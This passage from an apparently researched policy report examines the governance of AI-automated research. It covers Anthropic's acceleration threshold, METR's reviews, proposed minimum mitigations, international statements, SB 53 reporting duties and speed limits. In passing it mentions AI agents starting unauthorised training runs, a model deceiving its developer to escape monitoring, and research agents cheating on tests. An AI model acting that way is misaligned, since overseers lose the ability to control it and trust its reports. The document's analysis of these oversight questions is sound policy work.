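The policy does require Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A long unattended search could therefore fall within the policy even if the model running it was never released. If a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. A critical reviewer can embarrass the company but cannot stop it, because the chief executive and another senior official make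 the final decision.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

In Anthropic's policy, doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year the company trains with three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient. The combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year.

The two baselines for comparison are the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

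An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the wording in April after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. The two readings differ greatly, since by the calculation based on Cotra's method, researchers would have to work about six times as fast to nearly double capability progress.

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence twice. After the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It thought the report itself did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

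The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than twofold. The private version, as quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

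*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account changed between 26 October and 10 November, partly through the prospectus it had filed to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
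| 5 November | METR publishes its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain. |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that "we have met this threshold". |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model, while the other rests on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models. The policy allows this, since the company can either "observe or expect" a doubling.

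According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The disagreement was about whether the acceleration was slightly below or slightly above two. METR's own estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3, which is too uncertain to use as a precise tripwire.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem by using forecasts. By the time benchmark scores prove that progress has doubled, the research behind them is finished, so a forecast lets the company act earlier. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. Investors and the public therefore know the company's conclusion but not which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

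The announcement's effect is also unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and on 2 December the company still listed the July version of the policy as current. The duty to seek outside review applies only once a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic reached its conclusion without saying that any existing model had crossed it. A strict reader could argue that the duty does not apply yet, but that reading would defeat the purpose of acting on a forecast.

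Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). For now, Anthropic's case supports a doubt that some researchers expressed in Field and colleagues' interviews. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Anthropic had one of the most concrete thresholds in the industry, and the company crossed it without having to stop anything.

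### Minimum measures for automated research

Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose four measures that every leading developer should take once agents significantly automate or accelerate its research:

1. People at the company thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even after automating that work.
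2. The company reliably detects agents that seriously misuse its compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
3. It quickly tells its own government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
4. It protects its AI software, including research agents, from theft by insiders and outsiders before that software could help anyone cause a catastrophe.

The first measure directly addresses the fourth premise, and comprehension audits are one way to enforce it. The second closes a loophole in compute limits, since an agent that can start its own training runs has no effective limit. The other two address cases where a company keeps a dangerous discovery secret or loses control of it, and would not slow a search.

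The main advantage of these measures is that competitors could adopt them without giving up automated research. But they are vague on the most important point, since companies could disagree about what counts as thorough understanding. The duty to inform the government works only if the company notices the risk, and Anthropic has admitted that it failed to notice at least one acceleration in time.

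### Keeping people in the research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, argue that companies should build AI that is good at doing research together with people, instead of AI that improves itself. They call this co-improvement.

Developers would create benchmarks and training data for research collaboration, as they have done for programming. These would cover skills such as choosing problems with a person, planning experiments together, and analysing failures. Unlike systems that automate the production of papers, this approach aims for better research. People would also learn from the work, so their understanding would grow along with the AI's abilities.

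Weston and Foerster claim that having people and AI do research together would be faster as well as safer. Past breakthroughs, such as training the neural network AlexNet on the ImageNet picture collection, took a lot of human effort and many dead ends. Since people and AI are good at different things, a team of both should find the next breakthrough sooner than either alone. People inside the process could also notice when the AI was pursuing the wrong goal. If Weston and Foerster are right, a company would not have to choose between speed and control.

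Some of the later evidence supports them. Amazon's agents stalled on a badly chosen metric until people stepped in, and the agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned good ideas that an experienced researcher might have kept. But in Anthropic's August study, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Claude sessions at Anthropic also spend most of their time waiting for people, and the amount of work lost to waiting grows with each month of progress.

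The claim about speed will therefore probably hold only while people contribute something that agents lack. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. When that happens, keeping people in the research will slow it down, and companies will need another reason to keep them involved. Bodkin and colleagues quote a list of steps towards AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. At the fourth step, which Cherny thinks Anthropic is moving towards, Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception".

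Co-improvement would not prevent superintelligence. Weston and Foerster expect it to lead eventually to a system that can improve itself, but expect people to have more opportunities to guide that system's development.

### International statements and the difficulty of defining what to ban

In 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on a much stricter limit at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their consensus statement, signed by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among others, opposes letting any AI replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement is not binding, but it shows that experts in rival countries can agree on the principle.

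The word "approval" leaves room for a company to claim compliance while agents do nearly all the work and a person signs off each result. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, so a company can honour the statement only if its staff understand what they approve. Clymer and colleagues wrote their minimum measures partly because the criteria for meaningful approval were unclear.

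On 30 November 2026, the British government's AISI published a primer explaining that automated research could bring forward capabilities for cyberattacks or biological misuse, and could move faster than people can measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. It also warns that each generation of AI will shape the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. AISI concentrates on actions that developers could take and on the evidence that governments and the public would need to keep track of progress. This is a sensible start, because outsiders can check little of the current evidence. But evidence alone does not slow a search, and AISI acknowledges that progress could also slow for other reasons.

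On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always stay in control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic describes. But the compact does not yet exist, and a group that large may agree only on general principles.

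In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

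The narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, addresses the worry about unattended searches more directly and would leave most uses of AI alone. But legislators would have to define the term. If they defined it strictly, as a process that needs no people, a company could avoid the ban by having one person click "approve". A loose definition would include agents that edit their own instructions, along with much of ordinary research. It would also include AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, since Gemini models helped speed up Gemini's training.

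A workable rule would probably have to name specific activities, such as using a new model for research before outsiders have tested it, or putting an agent's changes into a larger model without review. Companies could dispute whether the rule covered a particular change, but regulators would have a record to examine.

### Reporting duties and speed limits

Many AI rules apply only when a company releases a model to the public, so they do not cover the stage at which automated research happens. Bodkin and colleagues point out that some of the most prominent recent incidents involved unreleased models.

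California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it within 15 days.

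These duties barely slow a company down, since it can keep its search running while it writes the report. They affect the fifth premise by making it more likely that somebody outside the company learns of a failure in time. But the company has to notice the failure first, and it writes the risk assessment itself. The law also does not limit how much research AI may do, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

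Anthropic's chief executive now supports legislation to pace AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general effort to pace the most advanced AI, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits in medicine and science.

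A legal speed limit would keep a company that slows down from falling behind its domestic competitors, since they would have to slow down too. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it will not pace itself unless the rest of the industry does the same. A company in that position can sincerely want a speed limit and still race until one exists, so its support should not reassure anyone before then.

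Someone would also have to verify compliance. From outside, a data centre that runs thousands of research agents looks much like one that serves customers, so inspectors would need logs of a company's experiments and compute allocation, which are among its most valuable secrets. Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer so far. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would get access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. If other companies published automation levels for each type of task, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, evaluators could also compare the levels across companies.

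Verification between countries is much harder. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not let either country check what the other's research agents are doing. Amodei therefore supports both talks with China and continued export controls. If those controls keep American companies well ahead, the companies can slow down without losing their lead. Otherwise, each company will argue that slowing down would let the rival country get ahead.

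Strict limits could also hold back research that makes AI safer. Anthropic's August study used unattended agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, and a broad ban on automated AI research would have stopped it. Lifland and colleagues' cap avoids this by applying only to capabilities research, but capabilities and safety research are not always separable. When AIDE² rewrote its research agent, the new version scored higher on nearly every test and also cheated less often, although nobody had selected for that. A regulator would have had to decide in advance whether this was capabilities or safety research.
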